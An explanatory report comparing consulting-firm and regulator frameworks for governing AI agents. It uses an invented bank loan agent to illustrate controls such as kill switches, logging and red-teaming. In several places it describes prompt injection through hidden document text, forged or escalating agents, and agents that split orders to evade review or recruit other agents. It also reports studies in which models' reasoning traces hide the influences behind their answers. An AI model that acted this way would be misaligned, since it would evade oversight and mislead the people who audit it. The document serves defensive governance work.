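# Technology risk governance for agentic AI: what consulting firms, standards bodies and regulators ask for

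## AI agents, technology risk and how companies control it

Technology risk is the chance of loss or harm from the failure, misuse or compromise of an organisation's technology. Companies have long governed it by listing what could go wrong, restricting who may use each system, and carrying out audits. These practices developed around software that follows fixed rules and staff who make the decisions. An AI agent is an AI system that, rather than following fixed rules, plans steps towards a goal and carries them out through software tools with limited human direction. A company that deploys one therefore hands over some decisions it used to reserve for people.

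### The parts of an agent

Definitions of an agent vary. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents by their common features. They plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, to reach a goal that a user sets.

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply. Instructions in ordinary language give the model a role and limits, and a memory keeps information from earlier steps or earlier cases. The model can only produce text on its own, so it needs tools to act. A tool is a piece of software that the model calls by writing a request in a set form, for example to look up a record, send an email or make a payment. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result, the model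 chooses the next step, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

Permissions determine what each tool can access or change. For example, a payment system with a 5,000-euro limit rejects any larger payment whatever the model writes, whereas a model that is only instructed to stay under the limit will usually do so. IMDA advises companies to enforce human approval through the system where they can, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its instructions.

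IMDA also separates an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is what the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach its goal, which depends on its instructions and how closely people are involved. An agent that can search every file in a company however it chooses, but cannot change any of them, has a lot of autonomy and a modest action-space. Risk teams say there is a "human in the loop" when a person approves each action before it happens, and a "human on the loop" when a person watches and can step in.

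### An invented example: the loan agent

In this fictional example, a bank uses an agent to handle 2,000 personal loan applications a day. The agent reads the documents that applicants upload, such as payslips and bank statements. It queries a credit bureau, which keeps records of people's borrowing and repayment, and then scores each applicant on how likely they are to repay. It approves loans of up to 5,000 euros itself and passes larger ones to staff. The bank therefore has a human in the loop for loans above 5,000 euros and, at best, a human on the loop for the rest.

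It can fail in at least four ways:

- A wrong refusal. The agent misreads a monthly salary as a yearly one and turns down someone who would have repaid. The bank may never find out, since the applicant borrows elsewhere and leaves no missed payment behind.
- A wrong payment. The money goes to someone who cannot repay, or to the wrong account.
- A data leak. One applicant's salary turns up in a letter to another.
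- Manipulation through a submitted document. An applicant hides a line of white text on a white page, telling the model to treat the income as verified. This is a prompt injection: text that arrives as data and that the model follows as an instruction. It can cause any of the other three failures.

### Why acting differs from answering

An agent's mistake may take effect before anyone sees it, whereas a person still has to read a chatbot's wrong answer and act on it. *Agentic AI from principles to practice*, a guide for executives from the accounting and consulting firm Forvis Mazars, lists submitting a filing, initiating a payment, deleting a record and sending a message as actions that are hard or impossible to reverse. Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on the law. IMDA points out that some changes create obligations to other people, as when an agent enters into a contract.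 A bank can correct a credit score in its own database in seconds, but it needs the borrower's cooperation or a court order to undo a loan it has signed and paid out.

Errors also compound across steps. If the loan agent takes five steps per application, gets each one right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes about 95% of applications (0.99⁵) without an error. About 98 of the day's 2,000 applications then contain at least one. In practice, errors are often not independent, because a later step relies on the earlier result. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure and then orders far too much or too little stock.

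A language model usually picks each next word partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same application can take a different path from one run to the next. Passing a test once is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary software. Forvis Mazars adds that an agent may behave correctly most of the time and go wrong only in unusual cases, which a short test is least likely to cover.

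Finally, the agent holds its own credentials for the credit bureau and the payment system, so anyone who manipulates the agent gains some use of them. The usual safeguard is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task needs. The loan agent might be able to open the current applicant's credit record but not search the bureau's other records. Forvis Mazars finds that agents may get broader access than their role requires, and cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which only 18% of respondents were highly confident that their identity and access management systems could handle agents. Persistent memory adds to the risk, because details from one customer's case can resurface in another's, and a manipulated memory can distort decisions for a long time before anyone notices.

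An agent's speed increases all of these risks. The 5,000-euro limit applies to each loan but doesn't cap the daily total, so 2,000 approvals at the limit in one day would come to 10 million euros.

### How companies handled technology risk before agents

The basic tool is the risk register, a running list of what could go wrong. NIST, the US standards agency, sets out a template in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025). Each entry describes a scenario and estimates its likelihood and impact, which together make up the exposure. It also records the response, the cost of the response, the current status and the risk owner, who is accountable for keeping the risk within the organisation's requirements. An entry for the loan agent might describe a scenario in which an applicant submits a document with hidden instructions, the agent approves a loan it should refuse,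 and the bank loses the money. The owner would be the head of consumer lending.

Inherent risk is the risk before controls, and residual risk is what remains after them. If the loan agent would make ten bad loans a day without controls, at an average loss of 2,000 euros each, the inherent risk is 20,000 euros a day. If a separate check against the salary payments on the applicant's bank statement stops eight of the ten, the residual risk is 4,000 euros a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on the bank's risk appetite, which is the amount and type of risk its leaders are willing to take, and on its risk tolerance. The tolerance turns the appetite into a narrower limit that staff can measure, such as a maximum loss per week.

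The 20,000 is the weakest figure in this calculation, because no bank will run the agent without controls to measure it. NIST mostly uses the term "current risk" instead, because an organisation has usually taken at least some steps to reduce risk already. For a new agent, there is little history to support even the estimate of current risk, or the estimate of how much a control reduces it.

A control is a measure that prevents, detects or corrects an unwanted event. A Packt textbook for auditors lists access procedures and the authorisation of transactions as preventive controls, and log monitoring as a detective control. Corrective controls limit the damage afterwards. For the loan agent, the payment limit is preventive, a daily comparison of approvals with the normal pattern is detective, and halting the agent and reopening the affected cases is corrective. Prevention matters more when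 actions are irreversible, because a review the next morning can only find a wrong payment after the money has gone.

Controls also differ in how much they cover. The *FISCAM Security Management Questionnaire* (2026), issued with the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit manual, defines general controls as those that apply to all or much of an organisation's information systems. General IT controls include those over access, system changes, the division of duties and recovery from disruption. Application controls are built into a particular program, and user controls are checks that people perform. GAO warns that weak general controls can undermine the other two types. For example, the 5,000-euro limit offers little protection if anyone in the IT department can change it without being noticed.

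Two of these general controls, change management and segregation of duties, do not fit agents well. Change management, which GAO treats under configuration management, requires staff to authorise, test and review a change before it goes live. For ordinary software that mostly means changes to code and settings, but an agent's behaviour can also shift when a supplier updates the model or someone rewords a sentence in the instructions. *Governing Agentic AI in Financial Institutions*, a white paper from IBM's financial-regulation consultancy, IBM Promontory, therefore calls for formal approval of changes to prompts and tools as well. Segregation of duties means that no individual controls every critical stage of a process. The loan agent reads the evidence, scores the applicant and approves the loan, a combination of powers that a bank would not give a clerk. The bank could assign the stages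 to separate agents with separate credentials, but two agents that use the same model may well be misled by the same hidden text. A fixed-rule program that must release each payment would be a more independent check.

### The three lines model

Companies usually divide the work of running and checking controls according to the Three Lines Model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body. The IIA published a revised version on 8 July 2026 (IIA, *Statements of Position*). Management, the first line, owns the risks and operates the controls. The second line consists of specialists, such as the risk and compliance functions, who support, monitor and challenge management. Internal audit, the third line, gives independent assurance, which means it checks whether claims about a system or its controls are true and reports its findings. According to *The IIA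 Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), internal audit may also advise, provided it makes no management decisions, and its reporting line to the board protects its independence.

For the loan agent, the lending department is the first line and is accountable for every loan the agent makes, including those no employee saw. The agent belongs to no line because it cannot be held accountable. IBM Promontory would have the lending department monitor the agent and stop it when necessary. The risk function would set the thresholds at which staff must escalate a problem, and internal audit would check whether the arrangement works.

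The boundaries of the second line are less clear. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, the commentator Norman Marks objects that the new wording is broad enough to fit a great many functions, and that information security in particular both operates controls and advises on them. He doubts that the model still changes any decision a board would take. That seems too harsh for a bank that uses an agent, because someone outside the lending department has to be able to object to the 5,000-euro limit. But his point about security matters in practice, because a security team that issues the agent's credentials is running a control, and the bank needs someone else to challenge how it does so.

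### Decisions across the lifecycle

The AI lifecycle runs from the first proposal to retirement, and at each stage someone has to decide something.

| Stage | Decision | For the loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Does the benefit justify the risk, and does the task need an agent at all? | Could fixed rules approve small loans just as well? |
| Design | What may the agent reach and do, and where must a person approve? | The 5,000-euro limit; access to one credit record at a time |
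| Testing | Is it reliable enough to go live, and do the controls hold? | Repeated runs on past applications and on documents with hidden text |
| Deployment | Who authorises the launch, and how fast may use grow? | 50 applications a day before 2,000 |
| Monitoring | Should the agent continue, work under tighter limits or stop? | A jump in refusals from one region prompts a review |
| Retirement | When does it go, and what must the company keep? | Staff cancel its credentials and preserve its records |

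An enthusiastic company is most likely to skip the proposal stage, but IMDA states that some tasks suit a fixed workflow better than an agent. In IMDA's process, a company that finds an anomaly during monitoring goes back to reassess the risk and perhaps narrow the agent's limits. The records in the last row include the audit trail, which is protected from alteration and shows what the agent did, when, with what data and on whose authority. The company may need it if a customer disputes a refusal long after the agent is no longer in use.

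### How much force a framework has

Companies can draw on a growing pile of guidance for these decisions, and its force varies enormously.

Consulting firms' advice is not binding. KPMG's *AI governance for the agentic AI era* (2025) lists ten control considerations for agents and ends with a notice that its content is general and that no one should act on it without professional advice. KPMG, Forvis Mazars and IBM Promontory all sell such advice, so they have a commercial interest in the problem as well as experience with it.

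Companies can ignore a voluntary government framework, such as IMDA's, without penalty. More than 60 companies commented on the first version of IMDA's framework. Certifiable standards are also voluntary. A company that adopts ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, can have an independent body audit it and issue a certificate to show customers. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, not the loan agent's individual decisions.

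Companies must, however, comply with any law that applies to them. IBM Promontory describes the EU's AI Act as a binding baseline for high-risk AI systems across the financial sector. It says Britain, the United States and Canada rely more on supervisors and their guidance to oversee AI in finance. That includes guidance on model risk management, which is how banks list, validate and monitor the models they use. Supervisory guidance is not a statute, and its influence in practice depends on the supervisor.

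A document's wording is a poor guide to whether it is binding. In GAO's audit manual, "must" marks an unconditional requirement for the auditor. KPMG writes that organizations "must embed trust at the core", but companies face no penalty for not doing so. A contract can make such advice binding. If the bank buys its loan agent from a supplier and writes KPMG's ten considerations into the agreement, the supplier is obliged to meet all ten.

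## KPMG's risk and controls guide and its ten controls for agents

KPMG's general catalogue of AI risks and controls doesn't mention agents, but its July 2025 paper has ten controls written for them. A bank with a loan agent needs both, because each covers things the other leaves out.

### How a control catalogue works

A control catalogue pairs common risks with controls that reduce them, which gives a risk team a starting point. KPMG's *Deploying trustworthy AI*, published in the United States in 2025, sorts risks under ten "pillars": accountability, data integrity, explainability, fairness, privacy, reliability, safety, security, sustainability and transparency. Each pillar has one or more categories of specific risks, and KPMG lists "control considerations" for each risk. The guide draws on ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI framework and the EU AI Act.

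One risk category under accountability is "AI performance erodes over time". The specific risk is that staff find errors late or fail to act on them, and one control consideration is a periodic assessment of the system's outputs. A "periodic assessment" is too vague to audit, so the last step is to write down who does what, and when. In KPMG's sample wording, the system's owner reviews a sample of outputs every quarter and resolves any discrepancy above a set threshold within five business days. If the discrepancy is major, the owner withdraws the system immediately. The loan agent would handle about 180,000 applications between two quarterly reviews, so the bank would have to rewrite KPMG's wording before using it.

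The company then maps each control to a stage of the AI lifecycle. Some entries in the guide name a stage, such as bias monitoring after deployment, but most don't, so KPMG largely leaves this to the reader. The company also compares the list with the controls it already has. KPMG deliberately limited the guide to AI risks and expects readers to fit it into their existing controls over access, data and suppliers. For example, the bank could include the agent's credentials in its regular access reviews, but it may not yet have a control that detects hidden instructions in a payslip.

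Only some editions of KPMG's *Deploying trustworthy AI* include the controls. The 2025 US edition is an interactive PDF that shows the controls for five pillars on the page, but readers must click buttons to see those for the other five. The 2026 US edition sets out the controls for all ten. The 2026 UK edition is seven pages long and covers the risk categories but not the controls. It also has editing errors: its fourth step repeats the second, and the definition of security appears again under safety. A British bank would do better with the US edition.

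None of the editions mentions agents by name, but several of the US controls suit them, including an automatic halt when a system misbehaves and a check on every exchange between a language model and outside sources.

### Four types of agent

KPMG sorts agents into four types in its July 2025 paper:

- Taskers pursue a single goal through repeatable tasks. One example screens new customers' documents for compliance risks.
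- Automators run a whole process across several company systems. One checks a patient's insurance benefits, decides the claim and processes the payout.
- Collaborators work alongside a person and adjust to feedback, like an assistant that helps to write marketing copy.
- Orchestrators coordinate other agents as well as people, for example to schedule shipments and reroute them around disruptions.

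The loan agent is an automator, since it goes from documents to decision to payment across several systems.

These types describe how complex an agent is, which is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. A tasker that wrongly flags a customer could cause that person to lose their bank account, while an orchestrator that books meeting rooms can do little damage. KPMG also applies the same ten controls to every type, so the classification has very little effect on the bank's decisions, and the risk assessment has much more.

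### What the controls require

That assessment is the first control. The company assesses the agent's possible impact and assigns a risk level, which helps determine how much human review the agent gets. To do this consistently, the company needs a scoring method and someone outside the business unit who can overrule the result. If two people score the same agent separately and reach the same level, that is some evidence that the method works. Mistakes can have serious consequences because, in the process chart in KPMG's *Hidden Trust Boundaries in Agentic AI* (2026), systems with a low rating skip testing altogether.

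The second control specifies when a person must review or approve an action before the agent carries it out. The software should enforce this step, as IMDA also advises. Trying to bypass the step tests only the software. To test the reviewers, the company can add a few bad cases to their queue and count how many they catch.

The third control sets the agent's scope, which covers its objectives, the data and tools it may use, the decisions it may make, and the ambiguous cases it must pass to a person. A tester can check the agent's permissions by telling it to exceed them. Escalation is harder to enforce because the model has to recognise that a case is ambiguous. A tester could assess this by giving the agent cases that experts have already marked as ambiguous or clear, then counting how many of each it escalates.

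Visible reasoning, the fourth control, is discussed below. The fifth and sixth, unique identifiers and an unalterable log, only work together. Every agent and every employee needs a separate account, and the log must be stored where neither the agent nor its administrators can edit it. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that shared service accounts (logins that several programs use) weaken the audit trail. A good test is to pick completed cases at random and ask someone who wasn't involved to reconstruct them from the log alone. The sixth control also includes live monitoring with alerts, which the company can test by planting an anomaly and timing the response.

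The seventh control covers cascading failures, in which one system's error triggers errors in others. The company needs a map of every system that uses the agent's output and a way to stop them all at once. In the financial-reporting paper, KPMG adds that an agent may rely on another agent's wrong output because its task doesn't include checking that output. A company can enter a wrong figure in a test copy of its systems and see how far the error spreads.

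The eighth control calls for a fail-safe switch that turns the agent off at set thresholds, a fallback for the work it was doing, and a design that stops the agent from interfering with either. The simplest switch cancels the agent's credentials from a system the agent can't access. KPMG's *When AI moves from assistant to actor* (2026), a paper for boards, asks whether management has tested its shutdown mechanisms, and expects management to show that oversight works in practice as well as in policy. It is easy to underestimate how many staff the fallback needs. If a clerk can handle 25 loan applications a day, the bank would need 80 clerks to replace the agent, so in reality most applicants would wait.

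The ninth control is red-teaming, in which specialists attack the system as an adversary would. KPMG groups it with filters on the agent's inputs and outputs. The share of attacks that succeed, and whether that share falls after repairs, is much stronger evidence than the number of tests. When KPMG (2026) had one of its agents certified, it announced that the platform had undergone more than 900 technical tests, including prompt injections. A bank that buys such an agent should ask how many of those attacks succeeded.

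The tenth control is ongoing evaluation against benchmarks for repeatability, accuracy, safety, fairness and privacy, both for single steps and for the whole task. The company needs test cases that the developers haven't seen, with known correct outcomes, and has to rerun them on a schedule. KPMG also recommends regular retraining to prevent drift, a gradual decline in performance. But retraining changes the agent, so earlier test results no longer fully apply and the company has to repeat the tests.

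The table applies the ten controls to the loan agent. Apart from the 5,000-euro limit, the figures are invented and show only how specific a control has to be.

| Control | What the bank sets up | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk assessment | A "high" rating, because the agent decides on credit and pays out money | The risk function scores the agent separately and agrees |
| 2. Human oversight | Staff approve every loan above 5,000 euros | The payment system rejects a test loan of 5,001 euros without approval |
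| 3. Scope limits | Access to one applicant's credit record at a time; contradictory documents go to staff | The bureau refuses a second record; at least 95 of 100 contradictory files reach staff |
| 4. Visible reasoning | The full reasoning text, stored with each decision | Pairs of applications that differ in one detail get the same decision, or the text cites the difference |
| 5. Unique identifiers | Separate accounts for the agent and each employee | Auditors match 50 random loans to the account that approved each |
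| 6. Logs and monitoring | Every document, query and payment, in a store that administrators can't edit | An attempt to delete an entry fails and raises an alert |
| 7. Cascading failures | One command halts the agent, the payments and the letters to customers | A false salary planted in a test copy never reaches the payment system |
| 8. Fail-safe switch | Credentials lapse if approvals reach twice the normal daily number | In a drill, payments stop within a minute and no loan is left half paid |
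| 9. Red-teaming | A scan for hidden text, plus monthly attacks with new documents | Fewer than 1 in 200 attacks changes a decision |
| 10. Evaluation | 1,000 past applications with known outcomes, run again after every change | Error rates stay within limits that the bank set beforehand |

### Does visible reasoning show what drives a decision?

For the fourth control, KPMG wants agents to reveal the intermediate steps, assumptions, data and logic behind a conclusion. This is easy to build because many current models already write out a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer, so a company using agents mainly has to store it. But the model generates the trace as text, just as it does the answer, and the trace may not reflect what actually produced the answer. Developers reward these models for traces that lead to correct answers, and *Correct Answers, Invalid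 Traces* (2026) points out that this reward doesn't ensure that the trace is a valid derivation of the answer.

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reports what influenced the answer, and they often test this with planted hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful trace should mention the hint. In a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

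*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint in 41,832 runs. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Among the kinds of hint, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for a claim that the model had given the same answer before.

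The percentages depend heavily on the method. Young's second way of classifying the same traces gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in his test, nearly double the earlier figure, and he suggests that the gap comes from his more explicit hints, his broader criteria and possible updates to the model. A bank therefore can't use any of these numbers to measure how reliable its own agent's reasoning is.

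Young also found, in a rougher count based on keywords, that about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. If the bank stores only the explanation it sends to the applicant, it may discard the record that better shows what influenced the decision.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested loan decisions by giving seven models the role of a loan officer, with 2,500 synthetic applications. For each factor, they produced two versions of an application that were meant to differ only in that factor, and counted how often the decision flipped. They reported a factor as a hidden influence if it shifted approvals by a statistically significant amount but was cited in the reasoning for at most 30% of the flipped decisions.

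Every model had at least one such bias. Five of the seven approved women more often than men, by 1.7 to 2.8 percentage points. Three favoured applicants with better English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points. If 500 of the loan agent's daily applicants wrote poor English, a gap of 4.8 points would mean 24 fewer approvals a day. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often but cited religion in only 12.4% of the flipped decisions. For two versions of one application with identical finances, it gave explanations that would each have seemed sensible to a reviewer who saw only that one. One treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern, and the other said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed them.

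The models date from 2025, so the effect sizes may not hold for the models a bank would buy now. The rewritten applications sometimes changed more than the intended factor, and the method can't determine whether a factor is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants, the method caught 85% of the planted biases and missed the rest. Still, it is the most useful test here for the bank, because it doesn't require access to the model's internals or rely on the model's own account.

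Another problem is timing. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when nine open-weight models settled on an answer internally with when the answer appeared in the reasoning trace. The two points often differed, most commonly because the trace continued after the model had settled. The paper concludes that traces are imperfect but not useless for oversight.

### Why investigators still want the trace

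An incomplete trace can still help an investigator. Suppose the loan agent refuses an applicant who earns 3,000 euros a month, and the trace records "annual income: 3,000 euros". The investigator can spot a likely cause in seconds and search the other traces for the same mistake. In *Architecting agentic AI for scale and trust from the start*, a joint article from PwC Australia and Amazon's cloud business, Williams, Mediratta and Chen describe a customer-service agent whose performance drops in its third week. Without a view of the agent's reasoning chain, the operations team sees the symptoms but can't isolate the cause.

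Traces have already been useful in an investigation. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites 2026 work by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, which read the raw traces of a large group of interacting agents and reported that agents had recruited others into risky experiments.

Faithfulness also seems to depend on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. That is encouraging for agents that plan over many steps, but less so for a small loan, which a model might decide from the salary and debts without writing anything down. Arcuschin and colleagues note that even a trace the model needs may leave out some of what influenced it.

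So a trace that mentions an improper reason is a strong lead, but one that doesn't is only weak evidence that no such reason played a part, and the bank shouldn't offer it to a regulator as proof of fairness. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that anyone who uses traces as evidence should first test whether they represent the decision process, for example by altering the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. If its supplier allows it, the bank could change the income figure halfway through a trace and check whether the decision changes too. KPMG's fourth control includes no test of this kind. For the agent's actions, the surrounding software's logs are a better source than the trace, because they record each query and payment regardless of what the model writes.

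### What EY, PwC and Forvis Mazars add

The other firms' lists overlap heavily with KPMG's, but EY's *Building a risk framework for Agentic AI* adds a kill switch with several settings, from a warning through restrictions to a full shutdown. This would suit the loan agent because, if refusals jumped in one region, the bank could send that region's applications to staff and keep the agent running elsewhere. That would also make the shortage of clerks manageable. EY also wants companies to test agents in a sandbox, a closed copy of the real environment, and to use systems that verify interactions between agents.

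Williams and colleagues concentrate on proof. They ask whether the company logs the rationale for each decision, runs quarterly fairness audits across customer segments, and has a protocol for disputes. In their scenario, a customer complains about a refused refund after the agent has been live for a year, and the regulator gives the company 48 hours to show that the decision was fair. A bank could rehearse this with an old loan refusal. The research on traces shows that a logged rationale is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is still the model's own account, so the company has to rely more on the fairness audit.

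Forvis Mazars has the longest list, with twelve steps. It adds hard limits on what an agent may spend on computing, since an agent stuck in a loop can run up large charges before anyone notices. It also adds rules on what the agent may remember between cases, new approval after any material change to a model, tool or prompt, and orderly retirement of the agent. KPMG's ten controls for agents don't include a separate item for changes, but its general guide does.

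Forvis Mazars also describes a purchasing agent that avoids a manager's review by splitting a large order into smaller ones. The loan agent has the same weakness, because a 15,000-euro request could go through as three loans of 5,000 euros, each within the limit. The bank therefore needs a cap per applicant as well as per loan.

### Who sets the thresholds

KPMG asks for thresholds for monitoring alerts, the fail-safe switch and the evaluation metrics, but gives no values for them. The general guide has a few sample figures, such as the five business days and an 85% pass mark for staff training, but KPMG offers them only as inspiration.

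There are good reasons not to publish a single error limit. An error rate of 1% is harmless in an agent that drafts slogans, but it means 20 wrong decisions a day for the loan agent. The right limit depends on how much each error costs, whether the company can reverse it, how well staff performed before, and how much risk the leaders accept, and KPMG knows none of this about its readers. Companies could also treat a published number as a target and stop thinking about it once they meet it. Models change so quickly that a figure from July 2025 might be far too lenient now.

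The drawback is that companies can adopt the same list and end up with very different protection. One bank might stop its agent after ten wrong payments and another after a thousand, and both could truthfully say they have a fail-safe switch with a pre-defined threshold. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about Australia's voluntary AI guardrails, which lack prescriptive rules and so leave companies to show that their governance is fit for purpose.

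KPMG could have specified how to choose the thresholds without setting their values. For instance, it could have asked companies to record each threshold before launch, along with the loss they expect at that level, who may change it and what happens when the agent crosses it. The bank might then set the loan agent's switch to trip at ten wrong payments in a day because it has decided it can bear a daily loss of 20,000 euros, and an auditor could check both the reasoning and the switch.

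## McKinsey's deployment questions and the surveys behind them

KPMG's ten controls apply to one agent at a time, while the consulting firm McKinsey addresses companies that are about to deploy many. Its *Deploying agentic AI with safety and security*, published in October 2025, lists nine questions for technology leaders, sorted by when the company needs the answers. The paper also claims, less convincingly, that 80% of organisations have already encountered risky behaviour from agents.

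### Agents as insiders

McKinsey calls agents "digital insiders". In security, an insider is someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, who can do damage by mistake or on purpose. Insiders are already behind the firewall, so companies limit what each one can reach, record what they do and withdraw their access quickly. McKinsey wants the same controls for agents, which may cause harm through their own errors or because an attacker has taken control of them.

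The comparison suits the loan agent but has two limits. A bank can deter a clerk from stealing with the threat of dismissal and prosecution, but it can't deter software that way. Clerks also tend to make different mistakes, whereas agents that share a model or data can all make the same mistake at once. In McKinsey's podcast *Trust in the age of agents*, partner Rich Isenberg describes three agents that approve invoices, manage cloud systems and talk to customers. If all three learned from the same data, one attack that corrupts the data could disrupt operations, finance and customer service.

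### Five risk drivers

McKinsey names five "risk drivers", all concerning what happens when agents pass work or data to one another. To apply them, suppose the bank splits its loan agent into a data agent that reads the documents, a scoring agent, and an approval agent that also releases the money.

McKinsey calls a flaw that spreads from one agent to the next a chained vulnerability. In its example, a credit-data agent mistakes short-term debt for income. Say an applicant for a 5,000-euro loan earns 2,000 euros a month and has just borrowed 1,500 euros from a payday lender. The data agent counts the deposit on her bank statement as income, so it records 3,500 euros a month and no new debt. She already pays 400 euros a month for a car, and the 5,000-euro loan would add 230. The scoring agent calculates that repayments would take 630 of her 3,500 euros, or 18%. This is below the bank's 40%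 limit, so the approval agent pays out the loan. If the payday loan costs her 500 euros a month, repayments actually take 1,130 of her 2,000 euros, or more than 56%.

The scoring and approval agents worked correctly here, so testing only those two would find no fault. The bank has to test the whole chain with statements that contain such deposits, or check the recorded income against the salary payments. If one in 200 applicants had a deposit like this, the bank could make ten such loans a day, worth up to 50,000 euros.

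Data corruption propagation works in much the same way, but it starts with poor data. McKinsey describes an agent that mislabels a batch of clinical-trial results, which other agents then use to judge whether a drug works and to write reports for the regulator. The mislabeling is also a flaw in an agent, so the two categories overlap. The distinction is useful when repairing the damage, because correcting the data agent protects future applicants, but the bank must also trace every past decision that used the bad data.

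Cross-agent task escalation means one agent gets another to do something the first is not authorized to do. In McKinsey's example, a compromised scheduling agent in a hospital asks a clinical-data agent for patient records, falsely claiming that a doctor made the request, and the clinical-data agent releases them. At the bank, hidden text in a payslip might lead the data agent to tell the approval agent that a manager has already agreed to the loan.

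In a synthetic identity attack, an attacker forges an agent instead of compromising a real one. In McKinsey's example, the attacker poses as an insurer's claims agent and obtains policyholders' claim histories. But when McKinsey (2025) reprinted the article in its risk journal, the accompanying chart defined the same risk as using agents to simulate identities and generate fraud. These are different attacks. A bank can stop a forged scoring agent by checking the credentials behind each message, but that won't stop a fraudster whose agents invent loan applicants.

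The last driver, untraceable data leakage, arises when agents exchange data that nobody logs. For example, a bank's customer-support agent might send a transaction history to an outside fraud-detection agent and include personal details that the recipient doesn't need. Without a log, the bank can't tell the customer what data left its systems, and it may not know that any did.

### The questions at each stage

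Before a company uses any agents, McKinsey asks whether its AI policy covers them, whether its risk management can handle them, and whether it is set up to govern them over their whole lifecycle. Much of the work is extending identity and access management (the systems and procedures that determine who may use what) to agents. Agents need defined roles and an approval process for access, and the company must review how suppliers' agents interact with its own systems. For each agent, the company records the underlying model, where it runs, the data it uses, its access rights, how critical its task is and which other agents it depends on. The company also names an owner and the people responsible for decisions, security and compliance.

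McKinsey also wants the company to list the laws that already apply. One example is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. This matters for an agent that decides on small loans with no person involved.

Before each use case, McKinsey asks whether the company has oversight of all its agent projects and the skills to secure them. For oversight, it calls for a central portfolio that lists every agent in use, in a pilot or planned, with its business, IT and security owners. McKinsey includes pilots because they multiply quickly with little oversight. It doesn't explain how to find unreported agents, which are the most likely to cause trouble. The bank could compare the portfolio with the credentials it has issued and the bills it receives from model suppliers. For skills, the company compares what its staff can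 do with what its plans require, and trains security engineers to work out how someone might attack an agent.

Four questions remain for deployment. The first concerns the connections between agents, where every message should be authenticated, logged and subject to permissions. Authentication stops the forged scoring agent because it shows which agent sent a message, but it doesn't show that the content is true. McKinsey considers the shared protocols for these messages immature and advises companies to add safeguards now. Isenberg would route the messages through a gateway, a single control point that enforces the rules on every exchange.

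McKinsey next asks who can use the agents and whether they use them appropriately. Access rules should cover both people and agents, with filters on inputs and outputs to block manipulation. Isenberg adds that the same agent may need different access for different jobs, so access should be temporary and depend on the task.

To make actions traceable, McKinsey wants logs of actions, prompts, decisions, intermediate reasoning and changes in the agent's internal state. As with KPMG's fourth control, the logged reasoning may leave out what drove a decision.

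Finally, every critical agent needs a contingency plan. The company simulates an agent that stops responding, drifts from its objective, turns malicious or claims powers it doesn't have, and prepares a way to terminate it and a fallback for its work. EY's sandbox is for tests, but McKinsey also wants the live agent to run in a contained environment, with defined access to data and networks, so that staff can isolate it at once. Isenberg argues that the logs should trigger the kill switch, because agents act too fast for a manual decision.

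### What the questions add to a list of controls

McKinsey mainly adds a view of the whole company. The loan agent could pass all ten of KPMG's controls while another team's unlisted agent reads the same credit records. McKinsey also puts the work in a sensible order, since a bank can't set access rules for agents it doesn't know about. It treats missing skills as a separate risk.

But McKinsey gives no thresholds and hardly any guidance on how to test whether an answer is true. A head of technology could answer yes to all nine questions without showing anyone a result. The article also has no question about how a wrongly refused applicant could get the decision corrected.

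McKinsey also matches controls to only two of its five risk drivers. The portfolio and logs reduce untraceable leakage, while access management, filters, the sandbox and the contingency plan contain an agent that tries to escalate. McKinsey matches no controls to the chained error at the top of its list. Authentication would not stop the false income, because the message does come from the data agent, and the log would help only after the bank had paid.

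Isenberg advises boards to ask sharper questions: whether the company has a complete inventory of agents and their owners, how it tiers autonomy by risk, whether agents have verified identities and least-privilege access, whether it can reconstruct decisions from end to end, and whether it has a real rollback plan. Apart from the question about tiers, he mostly wants yes-or-no answers. Several 2026 surveys asked companies similar questions.

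### Where the 80 percent comes from

McKinsey's footnote for the 80% figure cites *AI agents* (2025), a report from SailPoint, which sells identity and access management software. The research firm Dimensional Research surveyed 353 people with security responsibilities at companies with at least 1,000 employees and offered them a token payment. It published no margin of error.

The survey asked what actions the company's agents had performed "beyond its intended scope", and respondents could tick several answers. The most common answer was access to unintended systems, at 39%, while 33% ticked access to inappropriate data, 31% inappropriate sharing and 23% revealing access credentials. But 26% ticked "utilized the internet", which may be harmless. SailPoint got its 80% figure by subtracting from 100 the 20% who said their agents had never performed an unintended action.

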